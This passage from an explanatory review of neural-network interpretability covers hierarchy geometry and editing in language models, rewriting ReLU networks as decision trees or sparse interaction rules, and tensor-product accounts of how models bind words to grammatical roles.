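They also repeated Park and colleagues' test on artificial vectors built only from the fitted curve. The step from parent to child was again nearly at right angles to the parent. Gemma's right angles are therefore not evidence that it has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

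The taxonomy is still real. The curve takes distances in WordNet as its input, so it works only because people's writing already reflects which things are kinds of which. The study shows that word counts are enough to produce such a layout, but other factors may also have shaped Gemma's. Its theory covers word2vec, not the training of transformers.

### The same word in different sentences

Park and colleagues and Nava and Wyart both use one fixed output vector per token, but inside a model the vector for "dog" depends on the sentence. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how such vectors change with the prompt in 23 language models from six families. For about 1,000 words, they compared the neutral prompt "Thinking of the following concept" with five others, such as one about the word's conceptual category and one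 about its sensory properties.

Different words moved in different directions. The most common direction accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the variation, so no single "think of its category" vector would describe the change well. But words for concrete things moved in more uniform directions than abstract words did, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less.

Different models partly shared these patterns. Hu and colleagues predicted how a word would move in one model by averaging the movements of other words in that model, giving more weight to words whose movements resembled the target word's in a second model. The predictions were significantly better than chance. They also report that co-occurrence cannot fully account for the similarity in how models relate concepts, and that this similarity collapses when the context is scrambled. This limits how far word counts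 can explain what happens inside a model, but it doesn't contradict Nava and Wyart, whose theory specifically concerns fixed vectors and taxonomies.

Whitening applies only to the output layer, and Park and colleagues left open how to measure angles in earlier layers. In those layers, ordinary angles predict the model's behaviour for some properties. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 directions from pairs of opposites such as "beautiful" and "ugly" in the middle layers of Llama models. Many of these directions were far from perpendicular. Moving a word along one direction also changed how the model rated the word on other scales, and the change was larger when the cosine between the directions was larger. For example, moving "piano" towards "beautiful" would probably make the model call it "soft" as well. It may therefore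 be hard to find a vector in these layers that changes only one property, as Park and colleagues' definition requires.

### Editing the parent and watching the grandparent

If a model uses a taxonomy, changing its representation of a thing's immediate category should also change its answers about higher categories. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four models with places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

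For sentences such as "Tokyo is part of Japan", they estimated how small changes to the vector for "Tokyo" in one layer affect the vector for "Japan" in a later layer. They averaged over many examples and reversed the calculation to get a direction for "part of Japan". To check that the method worked on new material, they fitted it on some branches of each hierarchy and tested it on others. For places, they fitted it on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested it on Asia and Africa.

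In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions identified the correct parent 75 percent of the time, averaged over the five domains. Subtracting the old parent's direction and adding a new one made the model prefer the new parent in 56 percent of cases. Random changes of the same size almost never did. For organisms, the gap between identifying parents and changing them was much larger in Qwen3 14B, where the directions identified 80 percent of parents but only 12 percent of edits succeeded.

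The main test edited only the immediate parent and checked each level above it separately. If an edit moves Tokyo from Japan to France, its region should become Western Europe and its continent Europe. If the edit moves Tokyo to China instead, its region should remain Eastern Asia and its continent Asia. In Llama 3.1 8B, the region and the continent each stayed the same in 85 percent of the cases where they should have. When all three levels should have changed, the country changed in 30 percent of cases, the region in 56 percent and the continent in 63 percent.

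These results show that the edited vectors affect more than one level of the hierarchy. But if the model worked out the continent from the country, the continent should not change more often than the country. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers used different example questions for each level and counted a change as soon as the new label scored higher than the old one. Still, a simpler explanation is that the direction for "part of France" comes from many French places, so it probably includes what they share with other European places, just as the mammal vector in the toy example includes the animal vector. Adding it could change all three levels at once, without the model inferring one from another. Sakata and colleagues say that their results do not establish that an edit rewrites a symbolic tree or spreads through it step by step.

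An edit higher in the taxonomy would distinguish these explanations better. A symbolic taxonomy can store "every mammal is an animal" once and apply it to dogs, whales and numbats. In the geometric layout, each of these words has its own animal component. Researchers could change what a model represents about mammals in general, leave the vector for "dog" alone, and then ask the model about dogs. If its answers about dogs changed to match the edit, the model would be using a shared link. If only its answers about mammals in general changed, the model would probably be relying on a separate copy of the information for dogs.

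It would also help to choose animals that are usually mentioned alongside members of a different taxonomic group. In one of Sakata and colleagues' examples, the directions in Llama 3.1 8B correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans, the group that includes whales, but then placed them among fish instead of mammals. A layout based on word statistics could easily produce this error, since dolphins and fish both appear in writing about the sea, but a system that applied the rule that every cetacean is a mammal could not. The researchers had kept only items that the model classified correctly in a multiple-choice test, so the error shows only what their directions recovered. The model must have had some other way to reach the right answer, and an intervention would have to find it to show whether it works like a rule.

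## Rewriting a network's decisions as if-then rules

Some researchers translate a network's behaviour into if-then rules without looking for the parts of the network that carry them out. They do this for the network as a whole or for one photograph at a time. The rules are useful if a person can read all of them and they give the same answers as the network, including for photographs that were not used to find them.

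### Two neurons and four regions

Many image classifiers use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which sets a neuron's sum to zero if it is negative (the neuron is off) and otherwise passes it along unchanged (the neuron is on). For any one pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network therefore reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Each pattern has its own region of the input space, so the network is a piecewise linear function, meaning one made of linear pieces.

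Suppose a small network receives the snout and ear scores from the toy example. Its first neuron computes the snout score minus 5, and its second computes 7 minus the ear score. Both neurons replace negative results with zero. The network adds the first neuron's output to twice the second's, subtracts 3, and outputs "dog" if the total is above zero.

| Snout above 5? | Ears below 7? | Total | The answer is "dog" if |
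|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −3 | never |
| Yes | No | snout − 8 | snout is above 8 |
| No | Yes | 11 − 2 × ears | ears are below 5.5 |
| Yes | Yes | snout − 2 × ears + 6 | snout is above 2 × ears − 6 |

The average dog, at (8, 4), falls in the last row and gets a total of 6. The average cat, at (2, 9), falls in the first row and gets −3.

This table is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to the next. We ask about the snout, then about the ears, then apply the test in the last column. The tree agrees with the network on every possible animal because it does the same arithmetic. In a deeper network, a second-layer neuron computes a different weighted sum of the original inputs in each of the four regions, so the tree needs a different test for that neuron on each branch.

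*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree. Aytekin (2022) claimed more broadly, in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, that this holds for any activation function. However, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, treat smooth functions inside a network as something a tree can only approximate, which requires many more branches. The disagreement affects language models such as Qwen3, whose neurons use a smooth function.

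### How fast the tree grows

Each neuron can be on or off, so 20 neurons allow up to $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, patterns. With only two inputs, 20 neurons in one layer can produce at most 211 of them, because each neuron divides the plane of possible inputs along a line, and 20 lines divide a plane into at most 211 regions. With 20 or more inputs, all the patterns are possible, and a photograph has far more than 20 inputs.

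Adding layers makes the problem worse. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) describes an earlier result showing that the number of regions a network can have grows exponentially with its depth but only polynomially with its width. Counting the regions is also hard. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, for networks with two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard, so a fast method that always works is unlikely to exist.

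The individual questions also become unreadable. The final question in the last row of the table compares two measurements. Deep in an image classifier, a single question can involve every pixel value in the photograph, which makes it much harder to understand than a question about whether the ears are pointed.

The network is usually a shorter description than the tree. In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) designed networks in which $M$ neurons represent a tree with $2^M$ endpoints, which is possible because different branches share the same weights. Writing out the tree removes this sharing. Even in the toy example, the question about ears appears once in the network but on both branches of the tree.

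Monke and colleagues made the conversion faster, but they acknowledge that the trees may be too complex to understand and that image tasks can still be too large. They use the tree to calculate how much each input contributed to an answer. In cases where they knew the correct contributions, their method recovered them and the common alternatives did not. This is a good use for an exact tree, but it gives people a list of contributions to read instead of a set of rules. The tree itself predicts the network's answer to any new photograph, but for a network that recognises cats it would be too complex for anyone to read.

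### Grouping the regions

In 2022, Black, Sharkey and colleagues at the company Conjecture proposed interpreting the regions in groups. They called this the polytope lens, because each region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. They gave each region a code with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. In the toy network, the average dog has the code 11 and the average cat has 00. Two regions that share a border differ in one neuron, so they usually transform their inputs in similar ways. Black and colleagues suggested that a feature might be a group of neighbouring regions.

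"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" clustered activation vectors from InceptionV1 and GPT-2. Most clusters had a single recognisable meaning. Some in InceptionV1 corresponded to particular types of animal, and some in GPT-2 to strings of DNA or specific emotional states. Clustering the codes also grouped similar inputs, although a code records only which neurons are on, not how strongly they are activated.

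One commenter on the post objected that almost any account would predict this result. If a network gives similar inputs similar vectors, clusters of whole vectors will have recognisable meanings, whether or not the regions matter. It would have been more surprising if a single direction with several unrelated meanings had just one meaning in each stretch between borders, but the experiment did not test this. Another commenter pointed out that every ReLU network has such regions, even one with random weights.

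A third objection was that transformers rescale each vector to roughly the same length before a layer processes it. If a vector's meaning depended on the exact region it was in, rescaling could change that meaning by moving the vector across a border, so training should favour meaningful directions instead. One of the post's writers found this reasonable, but replied that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful regions.

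Black and colleagues tested whether borders between regions are related to categories. They counted how many neurons switched between two images' activation vectors and divided by the distance between the vectors. Pairs of images from different classes had slightly more switches per unit of distance than pairs from the same class. The difference was statistically significant and more robust in later layers. This fits the finding that activation space stretches near a category boundary.

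When the researchers lengthened an activation vector without changing its direction, the network's answer often changed in places with few borders, where they had predicted many. They also found directions in both networks that mostly kept one meaning across regions, as the linear representation hypothesis would predict. They were not sure whether the extra complexity was worth it.

Clustering is also a limited source of rules because it puts each input in only one group. A cat in the snow and a dog in the snow might be put in different groups, with nothing to show that both are in the snow. The much larger stable regions found in language models may be a more promising unit for rules.

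### Rules about visible parts

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University studies how a network's answer changes when parts of the input are hidden, without examining its neurons. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a dog's face. A network might raise its score for "dog" only if three patches of the face are all visible, which amounts to an AND-rule.

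To find such rules, the researchers calculate an interaction for every set $S$ of parts:

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

Here $v(T)$ is the network's score when only the parts in $T$ are visible. For classifiers, the score is the logarithm of the odds of the correct label. The formula starts with the score for all the parts in $S$, subtracts the scores with one of those parts hidden, adds back the scores with two hidden, and so on. It comes from game theory, where John Harsanyi used it in 1963 to work out what a group of players achieves beyond what the smaller groups within it achieve.

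Suppose a picture of a cat scores 0 with everything hidden, 1 with only the ears visible, 1 with only the whiskers, and 5 with both. The interaction between ears and whiskers is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3. Suppose also that showing the nose always adds 1, whatever else is visible. All three parts together score 6, and their joint interaction is 6 − 5 − 2 − 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 0 = 0. Four rules describe the network's behaviour on this picture: ears add 1, whiskers add 1, the nose adds 1, and ears together with whiskers add another 3.

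The interactions among the visible parts always add up to the correct score. This follows from algebra and holds for any function, including an untrained network. Ten parts can be visible or hidden in 1,024 combinations, and the formula rewrites these 1,024 scores as 1,024 interactions. Li and Zhang (2023) acknowledge in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* that the interactions might be only a mathematical transformation. The rewriting becomes informative if most of the interactions are close to zero.

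Some simple rules need many AND-interactions. Ren and colleagues mention a network that recognises the sky from any blue patch. If one visible patch is enough for a score of 1, each patch has an interaction of 1, each pair has 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, each set of three has 1, and so on. Ten patches therefore produce 1,023 nonzero interactions. To handle such rules, the group's later work adds OR-rules, which apply if at least one part in a set is visible.

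### How many rules matter

Ren and colleagues tested three language models on sentences, treating ten words in each as the parts. On average, only about 29 to 51 of the 1,024 interactions were at least 5 percent as strong as the strongest one. They also proved that interactions must be few under certain conditions. The main ones are that very large sets of parts have no joint effect and that the average score rises steadily as more parts become visible. The second condition held for 85 to 90 percent of the sentences.

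Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) extended this to AND- and OR-rules in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. They studied image classifiers trained on ImageNet, language models with up to 14 billion parameters, and a network that recognises three-dimensional shapes. On average, between 10 and 79 interactions mattered, depending on the model. The 100 strongest interactions, a list short enough that a person could read it, accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation in scores across all the combinations of hidden parts.

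Separately trained networks also share many of these rules. Li and Zhang compared pairs of networks trained for the same task and found that 50 to 95 percent of one network's important interactions were also important in the other. The share was highest when they counted only the strongest interactions. For interactions chosen at random, it was usually below 5 percent.

To test whether rules carry over between inputs, Zhang and colleagues listed the 100 most common interactions for a category. On average, the list covered 83 percent of the important interactions in a photograph of a face with glasses and 69 percent of those in a photograph of a motorbike. A random list would have covered about 10 percent. But they apparently tested the list on the same photographs they used to make it, so these figures may be somewhat high for new photographs.

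A stricter test used two copies of VGG-16, each trained on a different half of an image collection. More than 70 percent of the first network's interaction effects for single parts also appeared in the second, compared with about 33 percent for sets of six parts. An interaction for a single part is that part's own contribution, so the rules that carry over best don't combine parts. Interactions among larger sets also grew stronger late in training, when the network had begun to overfit, or fit peculiarities of its training images.

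### What counts as a part, and how to hide it

How readable the rules are depends on the parts they mention. For ImageNet photographs, Zhang and colleagues divided an early layer's activations into a grid of 25 blocks and used the ten most active as parts, leaving the other 15 visible throughout. Using all 25 would have required about 33.5 million runs of the network for each photograph. A rule might mention "block 7 and block 12", and someone has to look at the picture to see whether those blocks contain ears and whiskers.

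Block 7 may cover an ear in one photograph and grass in the next, which makes it hard to compare rules between photographs. For the faces and motorbikes, people had hand-marked parts such as the nose, the mouth and the front wheel, so the success of those rules doesn't show that the network itself divides a face into a nose and a mouth.

Hiding a part is also difficult because something has to replace it, and the replacement can change the result. The single neuron in the toy example computes 6 × snout − 5 × ears + 2.5, and a positive total means "dog". Suppose we replace each hidden score with the value halfway between the average cat and the average dog, which is 5 for snouts and 6.5 for ears. The total with both hidden is 0. Revealing the average cat's snout changes it to −18, so the snout is strong evidence for "cat". If we replace hidden scores with 0 instead, the total starts at 2.5,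 and revealing the same snout raises it to 14.5. The snout is now evidence for "dog", because a snout score of 0 is more cat-like than the average cat's. Li and Zhang used average values for most of their data but zero for handwritten digits.

Ordinary photographs can't show which replacement is right. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) gives the example of two inputs that always have the same value. A model that relies only on the first makes the same predictions as a model that relies only on the second, so the choice between them is arbitrary. If every cat in a collection shows both its ears and whiskers, the score for ears alone comes entirely from artificial pictures, and the network may respond to these in unusual ways.

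Part of the sparsity comes from the method. There are many ways to divide a score between AND-rules and OR-rules, and the procedure chooses the one with the smallest total interaction strength, as *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) describes. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) reports that a method designed to find interactions shared by several networks gives sparser and more general results than the original formula. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure encourages sparsity but argue that it could not guarantee such a short list. This seems right, since 100 numbers can't usually reproduce 1,024 unrelated scores, but the list's exact length is less meaningful because it depends partly on the method.

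According to *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a little noise in a network's output can greatly change the interactions, especially those among many parts. An interaction among ten parts adds and subtracts 1,024 scores, so if the scores have independent errors, the interaction's error is about 32 times as large as a typical error in one score. The researchers therefore first estimate and remove small amounts of noise.

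The interactions are much easier to read than the tree but cover much less. They closely match the network on altered versions of one photograph, but a new photograph needs new measurements. The evidence that rules from earlier photographs predict those for a new one is strongest for the simplest rules and for parts that people have already named.

### Why a translation into rules is not a symbol

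Every ReLU network, including one with random weights that can't tell a cat from a dog, has an equivalent decision tree, so the tree's existence can't be evidence about how a trained network represents cats. The equivalence also holds in both directions, since Lee and Jaakkola proved that their networks can represent the same functions as decision trees. It is therefore no more a reason to call the network symbolic than to call the tree geometric.

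The regions in the tree aren't like categories either. In the toy network, "cat" is a possible answer in all four regions and "dog" in three, so no region stands for either animal. The total also doesn't jump at the border between two regions. For an animal with an ear score of 6, raising the snout score from 5 to 5.1 switches on the first neuron but changes the total only from −1 to −0.9.

A short list of interactions is more informative than a tree, because not every function has such a list. But the list describes a network's behaviour, which very different mechanisms could produce. The single neuron in the last example uses the nearest-average method, which is geometric, yet its interactions amount to two rules, one for the snout and one for the ears, with no joint effect. Zhang and colleagues stress that their proof doesn't depend on a network's architecture, and they suggest that it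 may apply to other kinds of system. Sparse interactions therefore reveal little about what is inside a network. The group describes the interactions as belonging to the whole network and not to particular neurons.

Researchers could look for activations that carry the joint effect of ears and whiskers, and silence them. If the extra 3 points disappeared while each part still added its own 1, the AND-rule would describe a step in the network's computation as well as its behaviour. The rule would still only require both parts to be present, so it would not amount to combination by position.

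## How a network tells "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats"

An AND-rule can test whether a sentence contains both "cats" and "dogs", but the result is the same whichever animal does the chasing. To represent the difference, a network has to link each animal to its role as chaser or chased. Cognitive scientists call the problem of making these links the binding problem.

Adding the words' vectors can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If "cats" is (1, 0) and "dogs" is (0, 1), both sentences add up to (1, 1) plus the vector for "chase".

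The network could instead have a separate vector for every word in every place, such as one for "cats-as-subject" and another for "cats-as-object". The sums for the two sentences would then differ. But the network would have to learn each combination separately, and nothing it learned about cats as subjects would carry over to cats as objects. A symbol system avoids this by using the same unit in both places.

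### Multiplying words by roles

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations as a way for vectors to do the same. This method treats a sentence as a set of fillers, such as "cats", each paired with a role, such as subject. Each filler and each role has a vector. Multiplying every entry of a filler's vector by every entry of its role's vector gives a grid of numbers, called the tensor product. The sum of the grids for all the pairs represents the sentence.

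Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). In the grids below, the rows belong to the animals and the columns to the roles. For "cats chase dogs", we add cats as subject to dogs as object:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

For "dogs chase cats", we add dogs as subject to cats as object:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

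The totals now differ. To find out who is chasing, we multiply each total by the subject's vector:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first answer is the vector for "cats" and the second is the vector for "dogs".

The role vectors don't have to be at right angles. If the object role were (0.6, 0.8), multiplying the total for "cats chase dogs" by the subject's vector would give (1, 0.6), which is "cats" with some "dogs" mixed in. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead removes "dogs" and gives (1, 0) again. An exact answer is possible as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. With more roles than dimensions, the answers are only approximate, because the roles interfere with one another much as features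 do in superposition.

A layer of a real network holds a list of numbers, not a grid, and there is no reason for its axes to line up with words or roles. McCoy and colleagues therefore use a more flexible version:

$$h = W\Bigl(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Bigr)+b$$

Here $f_i$ is a filler, $r_i$ is its role and $\otimes$ is the tensor product. $W$ turns the grid into a list and can also rotate, stretch or compress that list, and $b$ shifts every result by the same amount. The numbers in $h$ must follow strict patterns, even though they may look meaningless to a person. For example, the vector for "cats chase dogs", minus the vector for "cats chase mice", plus the vector for "lions chase mice", must equal the vector for "lions chase dogs". Few ways of turning sentences into vectors would satisfy this.

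### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

Ordinary networks aren't designed to use tensor products. To test whether they learn something equivalent, McCoy and colleagues first collected a trained network's activation vectors for many inputs. They then adjusted the fillers, the roles, $W$ and $b$ until the equation matched those vectors as closely as possible. Finally, they replaced the network's vectors with the equation's, ran the remaining layers, and counted how often the output was correct. This test is more demanding than a probe, which only has to find one property in a vector, because the equation has to reproduce everything the remaining layers need.

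They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the start and the end, so Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. They tested four architectures, including recurrent networks, which read one letter at a time, and transformers. For each task and architecture, they trained ten networks from different random starting points.

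The equation needs a list of roles, and the researchers tried five kinds.

| Kind of role | Role of A in C A T S | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | second | 6 |
| Position from the right | third from the end | 6 |
| Both positions | second, and third from the end | 21 |
| Neighbours | between C and T | 729 |
| Same role for every letter | present | 1 |

When the equation used both positions, its vectors led to the correct output at least 99.98 percent of the time in all ten recurrent networks trained to reverse lists. Across the 12 combinations of task and architecture, the average was 97.3 percent for one and above 99 percent for the rest. For the list-reversing recurrent networks, counting only from the right worked nearly as well, while counting only from the left worked poorly.

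Giving every letter the same role, which amounts to a simple sum, failed on all three tasks. Although there were 729 neighbour roles, they did worse than both positions in every case, so having more numbers to adjust can't by itself explain the good results. But when McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter, the simple sum worked fairly well. Networks seem to represent order strongly only if their task requires it.

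### Sentences in seven language models

McCoy and colleagues next tested seven language models, including Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. They examined the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence. In these models a token's vector can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so the full stop's vector is the first that can carry information about the whole sentence. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from this vector alone.

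The decoder made no mistakes on sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" in any model or layer tested. It also made none when it received vectors from an equation with roles for subject, verb and object.

In sentences with more varied grammar, positions counted from both ends worked better than grammatical roles, even when the researchers trained new decoders to output a sentence's grammatical structure instead of its words. The full stop therefore seems to carry mainly word order.

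The decoder did better with the equation's vectors than with the model's own. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it reconstructed 71 percent of the complex sentences from the model's vectors and 96 percent from the equation's. McCoy and colleagues think the model's vectors follow the structure with some noise, which they take as a sign that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly implementing them. The equation has an advantage, because the researchers give it the correct words and positions, so its vectors can include details that the model's have lost. But the decoder had never trained on the equation's vectors, and it could hardly have used them so well unless the model's vectors had much the same structure.

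Word order alone doesn't settle who did what. "Dogs are chased by cats" puts the dogs first but describes the same event as "cats chase dogs". *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared how four older models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, represent such sentences. The similarity between two sentences' vectors depended on whether the sentences had the same grammatical form, but not on whether the same person was acting in both. People's similarity ratings did reflect who was acting. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, also reliably captured who was acting.

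We would expect this if the full stop's vector mainly records which word is in which position. "The lawyer saved the author" and "the author saved the lawyer" have three of their five words in the same positions. "The author was saved by the lawyer" has only its first word in the same position as in "the lawyer saved the author", although the two sentences mean the same thing. A later part of the model could still work out who saved whom from the order of the words, so low overall similarity doesn't show that the information is missing.

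### Six tasks on one model

The experiments on full stops relied on a new decoder, so they don't show that the language models themselves use this structure. To test that, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20b do six tasks. It calculated sums such as 7 + −6 × 3, drew conclusions from pairs of premises, and predicted the output of short computer programs. It also turned sentences into the passive, the present tense and questions. In each task, they replaced the model's vectors for every token of the problem, in every layer, with the equation's vectors. They left the instructions and worked examples unchanged.

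The best equation modeled each token's vector as containing that token and all the earlier ones, with roles suited to the task. Sentences had grammatical roles such as "subject noun", while one role in programs was "second letter in list x". The roles also depended on which token's vector the equation was producing, so "cats" could contribute differently to the vectors for "chase" and "dogs".

GPT-OSS-20b scored 76 percent on the premises task, 94 percent on the passive task and above 96 percent on the others. With the equation's vectors, it scored almost as well, and the largest gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Equations in which each vector contained only its own token did worse, so a single vector seems to hold several pairs of words and roles.

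In the three sentence tasks, grammatical roles fitted only slightly better than simple positions, and the grammatical scheme also had more roles. The small difference is therefore weak evidence that the model represents grammar.

### Editing one word or its role

Because the equation is a sum, anyone can change part of a sentence by subtracting one pair and adding another. To replace the subject of "cats chase dogs", we subtract cats as subject and add dogs as subject:

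$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both columns now contain "dogs", so the sentence has become "dogs chase dogs".

McCoy and colleagues made edits like this to GPT-OSS-20b's own vectors and checked whether its answers changed to match. They tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the average accuracy was 90.3 percent. For instance, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8 percent of the time.

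Other edits kept the words but changed their roles. After one such edit to "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model behaved as if the economists were polite. In the tense-changing task, these edits worked 98 percent of the time when moving an adjective, 89 percent for a prepositional phrase, and 96 percent for a relative clause. Moving a relative clause sometimes also required changing its verb from singular to plural.

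Editing a word's own vector was usually enough to replace the word. Edits to roles worked much less well unless the researchers also changed the vectors of later tokens. So GPT-OSS-20b represents a word's identity largely in that word's own vector, but spreads its role over several tokens.

The researchers also tested whether these edits changed a word's grammatical role or just its position. They used two sentences in which they could move "popular" from fifth to eighth place, so that it described the librarian instead of the tutor. The librarian is the object of the verb in "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", but part of a prepositional phrase in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". If only position mattered, the edit calculated for one sentence should also work on the other.

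With the matching edit, accuracy was between 94 and 100 percent in all the comparisons. With the other sentence's edit, it was 7 percent or less in most comparisons but reached 61 percent in one involving relative clauses. These results are much stronger evidence than the fit does provide that GPT-OSS-20b represents grammar as well as position, at least in these tasks.

### Pairs that were missing from the fit

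None of these results rules out the network using a long list of separate items, such as "cats-as-subject". A sum of such items would distinguish the two sentences, and subtracting one item and adding another would work as an edit. The equation can also represent such a list. With two animals and two roles, each pair has its own cell in the grid, so $W$ can give it any vector. The fit would then succeed even if the vectors for "cats-as-subject" and "cats-as-object" had nothing in common.

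McCoy and colleagues therefore left out certain pairs, such as C in third place, when they fitted the equation, and then tested it on inputs that contained them. If the network combines words with roles, fitting the equation can produce a vector for C from lists where C is in other places, and a vector for third place from lists where other letters are third. Multiplying the two should give roughly the right result. If the network has an unrelated vector for each pair, the other pairs contain no information about the missing one.

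One missing pair is too easy, because a decoder could put the only remaining letter in the only remaining place. With three missing pairs there are six possible arrangements, so guessing succeeds one time in six. With $n$ missing pairs, the chance is $1/n!$.

To check the test, the researchers built one network that used actual tensor products and another that had a random vector for every pair. The equation matched both almost perfectly when it was fitted to all the pairs. When some pairs were left out, it still worked for the first network but failed completely for the second.

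For trained networks, the equation usually did far better than guessing. This held for every combination of letter task and architecture except standard transformers trained to interleave. It also held for all seven language models, apart from the first layer in some cases, and for five of GPT-OSS-20b's six tasks. The exception was arithmetic, where, in preliminary tests with two missing pairs, the best equation got 43 percent right, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

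The test also needed a penalty that favored using fewer dimensions for words and roles, because having fewer dimensions makes it harder to store each pair separately. In three language models, accuracy with five missing pairs was close to zero without the penalty and between 86 and 90 percent with it. Guessing would succeed less than 1 percent of the time. The penalty can't create regularities that a network lacks, so I think these results are good evidence of real combination.

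These results don't show that the networks can handle new combinations. The researchers withheld pairs from the equation, but the networks could have learned those pairs during training. McCoy and colleagues mention earlier networks trained with "hedgehog" only as a subject, which often made errors when it was an object. Perhaps training organises only the combinations it includes.

### Other ways to bind

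The researchers had to supply the roles, and a successful equation may have more detailed roles than the network does. A network that counts only from the left, for example, would also fit an equation that counts from both ends. The equation covers a whole family of binding schemes too. Since each role always affects a filler in the same way, we can rewrite the two-animal example as

$$h = A_{\text{subject}}\,f_{\text{cats}} + A_{\text{object}}\,f_{\text{dogs}} + b$$

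where each role has its own matrix $A$. This is a scheme that Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, a survey of binding mechanisms, call additive matrix binding. If the subject's matrix leaves vectors unchanged and the object's matrix doubles them, "cats chase dogs" gives (1, 2) and "dogs chase cats" gives (2, 1).

Additive matrix binding resembles attention, since an attention head multiplies information from one token by a fixed matrix and adds the result to another token's vector. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that the match isn't exact, partly because a single head's matrix can carry only some of the information. They also point out that a sparse autoencoder trained on such sums could have a separate dictionary entry for each role a feature plays, such as two entries for "cats" with no sign that they are related.

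Binding can also involve several tokens at once. One token's vector could contain a pointer, which gives the position of another token, or two tokens could share an identifier, a pattern that marks them as belonging together. In "the black cat chased the white dog", "black" and "cat" would share one identifier, and "white" and "dog" another. The identifiers could be different in every sentence, so a search for directions with a fixed meaning might miss them. Wattenberg and Viégas cite studies that found signs of both mechanisms in language models.

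In BERT, an older language model, the distances between tokens also reflect grammar. After a suitable transformation, the squared distance between two words is roughly the number of grammatical links between them. For example, if "chase" is at (0, 0), "cats" at (1, 0) and "dogs" at (0, 1), the squared distance is 1 between the verb and each animal and 2 between the animals, which matches the number of links. These distances are the same in "dogs chase cats", so they can't show who is chasing, though the direction from the verb to each noun might.

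### A board game and a counter

Binding matters outside language too. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies a transformer that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Earlier work had found 192 directions in its activations, one for each of the three possible states of the 64 squares. Lee and colleagues replaced this list with a tensor product in which squares are the roles and their states are the fillers. With it, they could recover the board state with 99 percent accuracy, using about 58 percent as many adjustable numbers as the list of directions. Edits based on the tensor product changed the predicted moves almost without error.

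They could also recover the original directions from the tensor product. With 64 dimensions for the squares, this had to work, because each square can have its own dimension and the product can then reproduce any list of directions. They also compared a version with 56 dimensions. This is a harder test because the squares have to share dimensions, but 56 isn't much smaller than 64. The squares' vectors formed a curved surface on which rows and columns were visible, so the form of these roles is not arbitrary.

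In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) looked for something simpler than a sentence, a variable that holds one number. They trained networks to read up to 20 tokens and then produce the same number of response tokens. In recurrent networks, they found a set of directions that carried the current count. Copying this part of the vector from one sequence to another usually made the network produce the number of tokens matching the new count. Copying the values of the two neurons that seemed to follow the count most closely worked only 40 percent of the time.

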